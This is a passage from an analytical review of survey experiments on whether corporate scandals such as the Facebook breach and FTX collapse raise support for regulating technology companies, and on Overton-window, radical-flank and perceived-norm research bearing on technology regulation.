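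Three questions asked about regulation of companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google in general, of their profits from private information, and of false or harmful content. A fourth asked whether people would accept more regulation even if it meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. Support for regulation rose in all four countries, with increases ranging from 0.10 points on a five-point scale in the United Kingdom to 0.32 in the United States. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, because the largest technology companies are based there. People on the left and right did not react significantly differently in any of the countries.

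The charts show 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones and so make it easier to call a result significant. Researchers often use them when they have predicted the direction of an effect in advance, and the results for regulation also hold at 95 per cent. A more serious problem is that the article described the breach and also told readers that Facebook had escaped legal liability for it. Some readers may have been reacting to the lack of punishment, which is close to an argument for stricter law. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that real news stories about an old scandal need something recent to report.

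Among centrists and conservatives who read the Facebook article, the share who strongly supported regulating technology companies rose from 36 per cent before the experiment to 50 per cent afterwards. Among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 per cent. Culpepper and colleagues conclude that the coverage created majority support across the political spectrum.

The 14-point rise in strong support is a before-and-after change among the same readers, not a treatment effect, because it does not subtract any change in the control group. Answering questions about technology companies may lead people to keep thinking about them for ten days, or to notice something in the news, whichever article they read later. If strong support in the control group rose from 36 to 42 per cent, the article would account for 8 of the 14 points. The randomised comparison does show that the article raised average support.

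The definition of strong support, an average above 4.0 over the four questions, also makes the rise look large. Someone who answered "agree" to all four would score exactly 4.0 and would not count, but changing one answer to "strongly agree" would make her a strong supporter.

### Caring, acting and getting angry

The article raised salience by 0.44 on a five-point scale across the four countries, and by as much as 0.55 in France and the United States. This may matter more for the theory of quiet politics than the change in preferences, since companies do well when voters agree with the critics but hardly care. However, the researchers asked how important the regulation of technology companies was to each person, not how it compared with other issues. A voter could raise their rating of its importance from 3 to 4, still rate the cost of living at 5, and never base a vote on technology regulation.

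In *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee surveyed 1,200 people in Australia in December 2018, after a public inquiry had kept banks' misconduct on the front pages for much of the year. Even after that coverage, fewer people called financial scandals and corporate corruption extremely important to them (34 per cent) than said so of the cost of living (55 per cent).

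Readers of the Facebook article also said they were more likely to take action on technology companies in the coming year, such as by signing a petition, contacting a representative or joining a protest, though nobody checked whether they did. The effect on these intentions was significant in Germany, the United States and the four countries combined, but not in France or the United Kingdom.

Culpepper and colleagues found that the readers who came to see the issue as more important had initially been unlikely to act and had less trust in government than other readers. They interpret this as a sign of dormant voters becoming engaged. They may be right, but people who give a low answer the first time have more room to go up, and often give a higher one the second time by chance. Comparing only people who read the scandal article cannot rule out this explanation.

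The article had by far its largest effect on anger, which rose by 1.58 points. The researchers calculate that anger carried more than 99 per cent of the article's effect on preferences, salience and willingness to act. For salience, that figure is hard to reconcile with their estimate that each extra point of anger added about 0.19 points, which would explain roughly 0.31 of the 0.44-point rise, or 70 per cent. The researchers also randomised only who read the article, so the experiment cannot establish that anger caused the other changes. A reader who learned that an app could pass on her friends' data might have become angry and, separately, concluded that there was a gap in the law.

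Culpepper and Lee's Australian survey included an experiment with three articles about the banks. The first told the story of the victims, the second called for punishment and blamed a weak regulator, and the third combined the two and accused both main parties of letting banks capture the system. The first and third articles raised anger and disgust by about one point on a five-point scale, compared with people who had only thought about economic news. Supporters of all parties reacted in much the same way. But none of the articles had a significant effect on support for financial regulation in the full sample.

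The capture article did change the views of the quarter of respondents who identified with no party. Culpepper and Lee had expected it to be the weakest of the three articles because it gave competing accounts of what had gone wrong. Each group included around 60 of these respondents, so the finding needed the larger test that the six-country study later gave the capture article.

The Australian experiment was too small to refute the later ones. With about 240 people in each group, researchers would miss an effect of 0.15 standard deviations more often than they would find it. Its participants had also lived through a year of coverage, so another article may have told them little. But a one-point jump in anger was easy to detect in the same small groups, so a large change in policy preferences should have been too. Evidently, many people who become furious with a bank do not come to want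 different rules for it, at least within the few minutes a survey takes.

### Two stories about FTX

The researchers who ran the Facebook experiment also wanted to study a scandal as it happened. They had baseline answers from a large panel of Americans, and assistants monitored the news, Twitter and Google searches for a big enough corporate story. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Less than two weeks later, the researchers were questioning 2,036 members of the panel, and in March 2023 they questioned 1,679 of them again.

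Two thirds of the panel recognised FTX as a recent news story. On a five-point scale of support for regulating cryptocurrency, these people averaged 3.76 and the rest 3.68, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The pattern differed sharply by party, however, as knowing of the scandal was associated with more support for regulation among Democrats and less among Republicans.

In March and April 2023 the same team ran an experiment on a new sample of 968 Americans. Reading about FTX raised support for regulation by 0.11, or 13 per cent of a standard deviation. This time support rose among Republicans but not among Democrats.

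| Comparison | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: people aware of the scandal, compared with people unaware of it | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Experiment: people who read about FTX, compared with the control group | No effect | +0.23 |

The researchers think the Republicans in the panel differed from those in the experiment because conservative outlets had focused on one dishonest man. In the panel, 41 per cent of Republicans blamed the moral failings of FTX's executives, compared with 18 per cent of Democrats. The experimental article combined material from newspapers of both leanings and carried no logo. It described the secret "backdoor" through which customers' money had left the exchange and explained how unclear rules had made fraud easier. Republicans in the experiment therefore read an argument for regulation that their usual sources had played down.

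Some evidence from the panel fits this explanation. Among right-leaning people, 26 per cent of those who had learned of the scandal from a left-leaning outlet blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12 per cent of those who had learned of it from a right-leaning outlet. But these people had chosen their own news, and conservatives who read The New York Times probably differed from other conservatives before FTX collapsed.

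Democrats' views may not have changed in the experiment because their scores had little room to rise. They averaged 4.18 out of 5 beforehand, while Republicans averaged 3.78. It seems less likely that months of coverage had already persuaded Democrats, since the same pattern appeared among people who had never heard of the scandal.

The panel and the experiment may not conflict, because they measured different things. The researchers wrote their cryptocurrency questions only after FTX had failed. Without earlier answers, the panel can show how people who noticed the scandal differed from those who missed it, but not whether anyone's views changed. Republicans who follow financial news may have been warier of regulation even before the scandal. The researchers adjusted for income, political knowledge and news habits, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

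The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but the researchers had predicted that Democrats and Republicans would react alike. With fewer than a thousand participants, the difference they found between the parties could be partly chance. A fairer test would use a new scandal with a politically active villain. It could also randomly assign readers to one of two versions of the article, one about the villain and one about the rules.

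### Hard issues and "Exxon Knew"

Banking, data protection and cryptocurrency are all hard issues in Culpepper and Lee's sense. In all six countries in the bank study, at least 40 per cent of people said they understood the important questions about finance only slightly well or not at all. In Australia, party loyalty did not predict what people wanted from financial regulation. Culpepper and colleagues also cite Green, Zelizer and Kirby, who found that scandal coverage was more likely to damage people voters did not know well, such as local businesspeople, than familiar figures such as state governors.

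If this is right, a scandal should change opinion much less on an issue where people have already taken sides. The best test so far concerns ExxonMobil. In 2015 the news site Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's own scientists had produced good forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s, but that the company later stressed the uncertainty of the science in its lobbying. Campaigners called the affair "Exxon Knew".

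Culpepper told Grossmann that he and Lee had people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States read about it years later. In the three European countries, readers wanted more climate regulation and considered the issue more important to them. American Democrats also wanted more regulation, but Republicans did not, and the issue did not become more salient to either group. Culpepper gave no effect sizes, so it is impossible to say whether the article had a larger effect in Europe than similar articles had in the bank and Facebook experiments.

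Culpepper blames polarisation as well as Americans' lack of latent anger at oil companies. Climate change had been a hard issue in the United States in the early 1990s, when Republicans and Democrats held similar views, but by 2015 it was the country's most polarised issue.

Polarisation fits the evidence fairly well. The explanation based on anger is harder to reconcile with the Facebook experiment, in which people who had been less angry at technology companies beforehand moved further (by 0.32) than people who had been angrier (0.13). Perhaps the angriest people were already near the top of the scale, whereas people in a country with little anger towards an industry find its misconduct less shocking. Both could be true, but then existing anger sometimes strengthens the effect of a scandal and sometimes leaves no room for opinions to move further.

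A YouGov poll in October 2021 found that 19.6 per cent of Republicans held oil and gas companies "completely responsible" for the climate crisis, compared with 60.2 per cent of Democrats. Vice's *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* reported that Republicans' views changed once they learned what Exxon had known. The pollsters questioned the same people before and after telling them, apparently without a control group, and people who had just heard an accusation could easily guess the purpose of the next question. Republicans who decided that Exxon had lied could also still oppose laws such as a carbon tax.

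Hostility to large companies can even increase opposition to regulation. In another American experiment, researchers told people that big firms cope with climate rules more easily than small ones do. Among those told this, people who disliked large corporations were more opposed to climate action, presumably because they expected the rules to help those corporations. Critics of a technology company face the same risk if voters come to believe that only very large companies can afford to comply.

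### Independent tests, real news and time

The bank, Facebook, FTX and Exxon experiments come from an overlapping group of researchers. Banklash, the website of the project that produced the bank study, lists Culpepper as an author of every publication and Lee as an author of most. The experiments also share many design choices. For example, the American control groups in the bank, Facebook and FTX experiments all read about Office Depot. Nothing suggests that the findings are wrong, but any weakness in the shared methods would affect all four experiments.

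Tests by other researchers are less direct. Culpepper and colleagues cite Chaudoin and Wilf, who found in 2019 that Americans' support for financial regulation responded to news stories about its consequences for economic stability. This supports the idea that people hold their opinions on banking loosely, though the stories were not about scandals.

Another experiment, in July 2021, tested messages about technology companies on 1,200 Americans. Participants read that a United Nations expert, a privacy charity or the Federal Trade Commission had called for action, either because the companies threatened the right to privacy or because they had too much market power. A control group read nothing. Overall, none of the messages made a significant difference. However, each group was small, and about 70 per cent of the whole sample agreed that large technology companies needed stricter regulation,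 which left little room for support to rise. Still, the contrast with the Facebook experiment suggests that people may react only to a specific misdeed, and not to an official's general warning that reveals no secret and singles out no wrongdoer.

Outside an experiment, people can also skip the news. FTX was on American front pages for weeks, yet a third of the panel did not recognise it. If the news raised support by 0.11 among those who noticed it and had no effect on the others, the average effect across the country would be about 0.07. People who noticed the news would also have heard from the company's defenders, who are absent from most of the articles in these experiments. Research on politicians suggests that other information can greatly weaken the effect of a scandal. Culpepper and colleagues cite Funck and McCabe, who found that a scandal reduced a candidate's support by 12 to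 26 percentage points when voters knew only the candidate's party, but often had no effect when they knew much more.

The bank and Facebook experiments measured opinion within minutes of reading, so they do not show how long the effects lasted. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, measured opinion again later. They showed 2,688 Americans videos that explained a carbon tax, corrected mistaken beliefs about how many other people supported climate action, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first but faded after several months. The videos were not about a scandal, and a misdeed may be more memorable than an explanation of tax policy. But if shifts in opinion after news of a scandal fade at the same rate, they would last long enough to affect a bill already before a legislature, as Dodd-Frank was, though not one that had yet to be drafted.

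A legislator also has to vote on a particular law, whereas the experimenters mostly asked about regulation in general. They mentioned some drawbacks, such as scarcer credit or fewer new inventions, but did not ask anyone to accept a specific loss. Someone who agrees that the government should do more about technology companies might still object to a bill that put a monthly fee on her email or banned an app her children use.

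## Experiments on extreme proposals and radical critics

If the popular version of Overton's idea is right, a licensing scheme for technology companies that seems harsh will start to look reasonable once enough critics demand a ban. Researchers have tested the idea in two ways. Some show people a set of policies with or without an extreme one. Others describe to people a protest movement with or without a radical flank, a group within the movement whose demands or tactics are more extreme than the rest.

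### Adding an extreme option

In 2017, the political scientist Gabor Simonovits published six survey experiments on extreme policies. All participants saw two mainstream policies on an issue, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some, chosen at random, also saw an extreme policy. The extreme policy made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that policy rose.

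Simonovits ran several small studies instead of one large one, so that no single issue or sample could account for the result. One study used a YouGov survey. Others used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where liberals are overrepresented. The size of the effect differed between the two kinds of sample, and he could not tell whether this was because of the workers' politics or because they read the questions more carefully.

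In the first four experiments, he also asked people to place their own views on the same scale they used for the policies. Seeing an extreme policy changed how they saw the mainstream policy, but it did not change where they placed themselves.

For example, suppose that 0 stands for the strictest possible regulation of technology companies and 10 for none at all. A voter at 5 has to choose between a strict bill at 3 and a lenient bill at 7. Each is 2 points away from her, so she has no preference. Then somebody proposes a measure at 0. The strict bill has not changed, but next to the new proposal it looks milder, say like a 4. It now seems only 1 point away from her, so she prefers it.

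| Situation | Strict bill seems to be at | Lenient bill seems to be at | Voter sees herself at | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme proposal | 3 | 7 | 5 | Neither |
| Extreme proposal at 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Strict bill |
| Extreme proposal at 0, and her sense of her own position shifts too | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | Neither |
| Extreme proposal at 0, and it puts her off regulation | 4 | 7 | 6 | Lenient bill |
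| Extreme proposals at 0 and 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Neither |

The tactic works only if the voter's own position stays roughly the same. If the proposal at 0 stretches her whole sense of the scale, she also sees herself as more lenient, and the strict bill gains nothing. If the proposal alarms her, the strict bill loses her support. It therefore matters that the people in Simonovits's experiments did not change their own positions.

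The example also suggests that few voters would switch. The point dividing the two bills' supporters is halfway between the bills' apparent positions, so it moves from 5 to 5.5. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, 5% of them switch. Simonovits likewise expected no effect in a group whose members all held extreme views.

An extreme proposal can even hurt the strict bill if it remains an option in the final vote. Voters below 2 are closer to the extreme proposal at 0 than to the strict bill's apparent position of 4, so in a three-way vote 20% would choose the extreme measure, 35% the strict bill and 45% the lenient one. Simonovits avoided this problem by comparing only how people ranked the two mainstream policies. Campaigners get the same benefit only if the extreme proposal drops out before the final vote.

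### Drastic demands and drastic tactics

The sociologist Herbert Haines began the systematic study of radical flanks in the 1980s. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he allows that radicals can help moderates, harm them, or do both at once. His best-known evidence concerns donations to civil rights organisations in the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations because more radical ones existed.

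Cause and effect are hard to separate in such histories. A group may turn to drastic tactics because the moderates are already winning and getting all the attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) therefore ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Participants read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied at random, and then about a moderate group, described to everyone in the same words.

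In the experiment on animal rights, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human consumption of animals. Its members either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood and entrails. In the experiment on climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

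Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a longer scale. Both increases are about 14 per cent of a standard deviation, similar to the effect of one article about a bank scandal. The tactics also sharply reduced support for the radicals. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals lost 0.95 points of support, about four times what the moderates gained.

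Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. This seems to contradict Simonovits, but his participants compared policies on the same question. The moderate climate group mainly wanted to educate the public and develop good practice, and it had no target date that would seem moderate next to "within a year". Participants did not rate its agenda as any less radical after reading the drastic demand, so there was apparently no contrast for the group to benefit from. Simpson and colleagues also suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their mission statements.

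Critics who want to break up technology companies or pause AI development mostly combine drastic demands with peaceful tactics, so Simonovits's experiments are more relevant to them than research on blockades.

Many real radical groups have radical demands as well as radical tactics, and this combination raised support for the moderate group less than radical tactics alone. When the group using radical tactics had moderate demands, its tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points in the animal rights experiment and 5.1 in the climate experiment. When its demands were radical too, the gains were only 0.05 and 2.6. The differences could be due to chance, though they were in the same direction in both experiments.

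Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments measure the effect of replacing a peaceful group with a radical one, not of adding radicals to a movement that had none. Participants also read about the moderates right after the radicals. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes people more likely to contrast the two groups, and that people might lump them together if more time passed in between. A movement's opponents will certainly encourage people to treat the groups as one.

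The climate experiment also measured support for climate policies. Radical tactics improved people's opinion of a moderate organisation but did not change their support for the policies it might lobby for.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. Social Change Lab, which had learned the dates in advance, had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a 2024 journal article, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

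Between the two surveys, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each one-point increase in awareness was associated with an increase of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points in identification with it.

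These links explain only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. If the estimates are in points on the survey's scales and reflect cause and effect, that increase would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth.

The rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate conference held at the same time. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference could explain the overall rise, but argues that it cannot explain why awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth and not with support for climate policies. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and perhaps more from Friends of the Earth. The first survey also put the two organisations side by side, which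 could by itself have produced some of the contrast.

Awareness is also hard to measure reliably. After the protests, 92 per cent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60 per cent also said they had heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up.

Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, but the data do not show that Just Stop Oil caused the rise. People who had become more aware of the group were slightly less supportive, though the difference was small enough to be chance. There were also signs of polarisation. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil supported climate policies less if they felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, and more if they identified strongly with it. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with each other, but not when they looked at how the same people had changed.

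### When radicals damage the cause

Other researchers have repeated the test with mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave 485 people in the United Kingdom and 455 in the United States a fake newspaper article about two environmental groups. Depending on the version, both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent. In the British experiment, about food at a university, the peaceful group gained support from the contrast. In the American experiment, about fracking, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. Reactions there were also stronger among people who already sympathised with the cause.

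The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for moderates in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The researchers told participants about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

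The French researchers would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. If participants were split equally among the five conditions, each had about 1,600 people, and an effect of 14 per cent of a standard deviation would be roughly four times the difference that chance typically produces. Either the French react differently or the effect depends on details, such as how closely people compare the two groups.

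It is less clear that extreme tactics usually reduce support for policies. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) had about 1,700 people in Germany read about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In some versions the protesters gathered in a park next to the ministry, and in others they blocked the street. Readers thought worse of the blockade but supported the protesters' demands just as much. However, these readers were a friendly audience. They had volunteered through social media and a mailing list, and they gave the protest in the park an average rating of 8 out of 11.

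*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) covers research by Nylund and colleagues, who questioned 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom. Extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for climate action. Samples of that size can easily miss a small loss of support.

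Researchers agree much more about how extreme protest affects the radicals themselves. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protests made people identify less with each cause. Two of these researchers also worked with Simpson on the radical flank experiments. The two sets of findings are compatible, since the same act can make a group less popular and its more moderate allies more popular.

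That benefit requires people to think about both groups. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, point out that people may see only one report about one protest, with no mention of a moderate group. They gave 1,907 people in the United Kingdom one such report and then let them donate some of the money they had just earned to a climate charity. When the report was neutral in tone, readers found radical tactics less acceptable and less effective than moderate ones, and those who thought so tended to donate less.

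Evidence from real protests is just as divided. Dasch and colleagues cite Muñoz and Anduiza, who found that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity, and Farrer and Klein, who found that Green parties got fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. But they also cite research on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which found that conservatives seemed more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals if both peaceful and violent protests had taken place near them. Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism*, a summary of a review of 50 papers, says that disruptive protests can make "extreme" ideas such as carbon taxes legitimate in mainstream debate. This does not strictly contradict the French result, because a policy can become a normal topic of debate while losing support.

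Drastic demands can backfire even without drastic tactics. In 2020, some American activists called for abolishing the police, and one commentator argued that the phrase alone shifted the Overton window. Minneapolis pledged to dismantle its police department. Yglesias notes in Slow Boring that the effort there collapsed, and that Democratic leaders came to see even modest police reform as politically dangerous. He contrasts this with health care, where he thinks Bernie Sanders's campaign for a single government insurer made Joe Biden's plan look moderate. In his view, the results differed because a single government insurer is a sensible policy that several countries already have.

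His explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it, and police reform might have stalled even without the slogan. Simonovits's experiments do not settle the question either. His participants saw extreme policies without any campaign for or against them, so they had no reason to suspect that supporters of a moderate policy secretly wanted the extreme one.

### Is it only bargaining?

During the 2016 presidential campaign, Laura Marsh argued in The New Republic that Overton had done little more than "repackage the basic negotiating principle" of asking for a lot to get more.

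Simonovits's experiments answer part of this objection. In bargaining, someone who could refuse gives way because a deal is better than no deal. His participants had nobody to bargain with and nothing to gain by conceding, yet a moderate policy still gained support when it appeared beside an extreme one. The extreme policy changed how they perceived the moderate one, which can happen even if nobody thinks the extreme policy has any chance of passing, whereas a bargaining threat works only if it is believable.

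But people could have predicted Simonovits's results without the idea of an Overton window. Psychologists were already studying how the range of options changes people's judgements in the 1960s, and Yglesias compares the effect to cinemas selling an absurdly large soda so that customers will trade up to a medium.

Marsh also complained that the window explains more about the activists who supposedly move it than about the voters whose opinions change. She thought Trump had mostly appealed to voters who already wanted what he proposed on immigration, rather than shifting the consensus. The experiments support her on this point, since Simonovits's participants kept the positions they started with. A politician who seems to have shifted opinion with an outrageous proposal may only have found out how many people already agreed with it.

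She later told On the Media that the Mackinac Center had been very successful, and mentioned that Michigan got its first private prison a few years after Overton proposed the idea. Because the supposedly extreme proposal itself became law, this is an example of persuasion or good timing rather than of an extreme demand making a compromise look mild.

Legislators do bargain, and Yglesias describes housing bills whose sponsors ask for a lot and accept less after other members object. He thinks this works only when those members already accept the basic case for building more homes, because people don't negotiate over an idea they consider stupid. A sponsor who opens with an absurd demand may therefore get no negotiation.

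### Legislators and rival extremes

All of these experiments questioned members of the public. Legislators may be harder to influence. A member of a technology committee has usually seen several versions of a bill, and lobbyists will remind her how each differs from current law, so another extreme proposal should do less to change her idea of what is moderate. She might still vote for a strict bill because she expects her constituents to see it as a compromise, or because she fears that something stricter will follow. An experiment would have to separate these motives, since only the first depends on a change in how voters see the bill.

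Companies can also use the tactic. If an industry's allies call for abolishing the regulator, a bill that weakens it may look moderate. In the example of the voter at 5, the effects of extreme proposals at both ends cancel out. In his last study, Simonovits showed some people both a liberal and a conservative extreme, but he used their answers to estimate what each extreme adds. He did not study what happens when two sides keep answering each other with more extreme proposals for months.

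Voters may move away from the middle when drastic proposals enter the debate. Marsh argued that Republicans and Democrats already have separate Overton windows. If so, a drastic proposal could make a strict bill look moderate to one party's voters but only alarm the other's. After a radical-right party entered the Dutch parliament in 2002, voters across the political spectrum moved further apart. If the same happened in the debate over technology companies, a strict bill might look milder to voters in the middle, but there would be fewer of them.

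## Experiments on what people and politicians think others accept

The Overton window can move even when nobody changes their mind about a policy, because voters and politicians act partly on guesses about what others will accept. These guesses are often wrong, and a single piece of news can change them quickly. Researchers have studied this using a court ruling, an election result, an online naming game and polls sent to legislators. None of these studies concerned the regulation of technology companies, so their relevance depends on how closely each situation resembles a dispute over such regulation.

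### The Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court gave same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the country. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people five times around the decision. After the ruling, respondents thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions stayed much the same. They found the same pattern in separate data that compared different people.

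One of the researchers adds in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that perceptions changed among both liberals and conservatives. The article also says that perceived support jumped twice as much as personal support had risen over the previous 15 years. Polls had recorded a rise of around 20 percentage points in that time, and an overnight jump of 40 points is hard to believe, so the comparison presumably uses some other scale.

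The whole country heard about the ruling at once, so the surveys had no control group. The celebrations that followed may have changed people's estimates of what others accept as much as the ruling itself did.

Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment in which they gave more than 1,600 people an article about the coming case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One version predicted a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage and another a ruling against it. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought others were more supportive, but they also became more supportive themselves. The evidence that perceived norms can change without personal attitudes changing therefore comes from the surveys over time, and the randomised experiment does not confirm it.

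Private attitudes may also change slowly after a law changes. Eric Hehman and his colleagues studied anti-gay bias across the United States over a longer period. Bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter article *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* In the 15 states that had not, bias had been falling but rose after the Supreme Court's ruling, according to Inverse, though Hehman suspected this backlash had since faded. States did not legalise at random, so some of the difference may reflect existing differences between their residents.

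In Overton's theory, public acceptance comes before the law, but here the ruling on marriage changed what people thought others accepted. A first law against some practice of technology companies might likewise make a second one easier to propose, unless the thermostat effect reduces demand for it. But a ruling on data protection would get far less attention than the one on marriage, so fewer people would hear of it and revise their estimates of what others accept. Because data protection is a hard issue, such a ruling could also change people's own views.

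### Admitting to an unpopular opinion

People also learn what their neighbours think from election results. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, varied this information without lying to anyone. In 2016 Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city. In 2018 the researchers told about half of their 1,600 participants from the area that Trump had won there and the rest that Clinton had.

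They then offered each participant a dollar for authorising a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants much less immigration. The donation cost the participant nothing. To make the organisation's views clear, the researchers quoted its founder's wish for a "European-American majority". They promised half the participants anonymity and led the other half to believe that people in the area would see their names next to their decisions.

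| What participants read about 2016 | Donated when promised anonymity | Donated when expecting exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won Pittsburgh's county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about the election made no difference to donations made in private. People who had read about Clinton's victory were a third less likely to donate in public than in private, while people who had read about Trump's were just as likely to donate in either setting. Apparently the news made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it, without making anyone more hostile.

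Bursztyn and colleagues explain this with a model of people who care both about acting on their opinions and about what an audience thinks of them. Let *V* be what a person gains by acting on her real opinion, *h* the weight she gives to the audience's approval, and *P* the share of the audience that she believes agrees with her. In the simplest case, where the audience takes her behaviour at face value, she hides her opinion if

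*V < h(1 − 2P)*.

For example, a legislator might gain 1 from sponsoring a bill she believes in and give her colleagues' approval a weight of 5. If she thinks that 30 per cent of them agree with her, the right-hand side is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is more than her gain, so she keeps quiet. If a poll of members convinces her that the share is 45 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 0.5 and she sponsors the bill, even though she likes it no more than before and its supporters are still a minority.

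Participants' beliefs about others changed in a way consistent with the model. Those who had read about Trump's victory estimated on average that 50 per cent of Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, compared with 43 per cent among those who had read about Clinton's. But the researchers asked for these estimates only after the donation, so some people may have raised them to justify it.

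Every participant read about either Trump's victory or Clinton's, so Trump's may have removed a stigma or Clinton's may have created one. An online experiment that the same researchers ran around the 2016 election favours the first explanation. People were less willing to donate publicly than privately in the weeks before Trump won, but the gap disappeared in the week after.

People also punish others less for an opinion they think is common. The researchers asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. On average they gave 78 to 81 cents if that person had donated privately, or publicly in an area where they believed Clinton had won. They gave 88 cents if the person had donated publicly in an area where they believed Trump had won, and 8 per cent gave nothing, compared with around 20 per cent otherwise. Bursztyn and colleagues think the Democrats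 were more lenient because such a donor might only have wanted to fit in.

This research is relevant to technology regulation only where people are embarrassed to say what they want. Few voters would hesitate to tell a neighbour that Facebook needs stricter rules, but a legislator might hesitate to propose breaking it up, or an engineer to call for regulation of her own employer. Learning that others agree could influence them more than another scandal would. A poll showing unexpected sympathy for a company could also embolden people who had been too embarrassed to defend it.

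### A committed quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority campaigners need to change a norm. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, winning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Players didn't know how large their group was, but every group soon settled on a single name.

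The researchers then sent in confederates who kept pushing a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the ordinary players switched. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

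The change is so sudden because players learn from recent experience. In the researchers' model, each player remembers about the last twelve encounters and picks the name that was more common in them. If confederates make up 15 per cent of a group and nobody else has switched yet, a player will have met the new name in most of those encounters only about once in 1,500 times. At 25 per cent, this happens about once in 70 times. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so with enough confederates the switching sustains itself.

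Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 per cent as a universal figure. In their model the tipping point is higher when players have longer memories, and earlier estimates from theory and observation ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The experiment does show that Granovetter's sudden jumps can happen among real people.

Changing a law differs from changing a naming convention in an online game. The players had no reason to prefer one name to the other, and they lost money whenever they disagreed. A company that expects to lose revenue from a new rule has a strong reason to defend the old one, and it can pay people to be as stubborn as Centola's confederates. The experiment had no such opposing group. A bill also needs a majority of votes, however much public discussion of it has changed. And if a quarter of voters tell a pollster that they support a rule, they are much less committed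 than people who push for it at every opportunity.

The experiment may be a better guide to how vocabulary spreads. If enough journalists and legislative staff start calling targeted advertising "surveillance", others may adopt the word simply because everyone around them understands it. That could help change the industry's image.

### What politicians think their voters want

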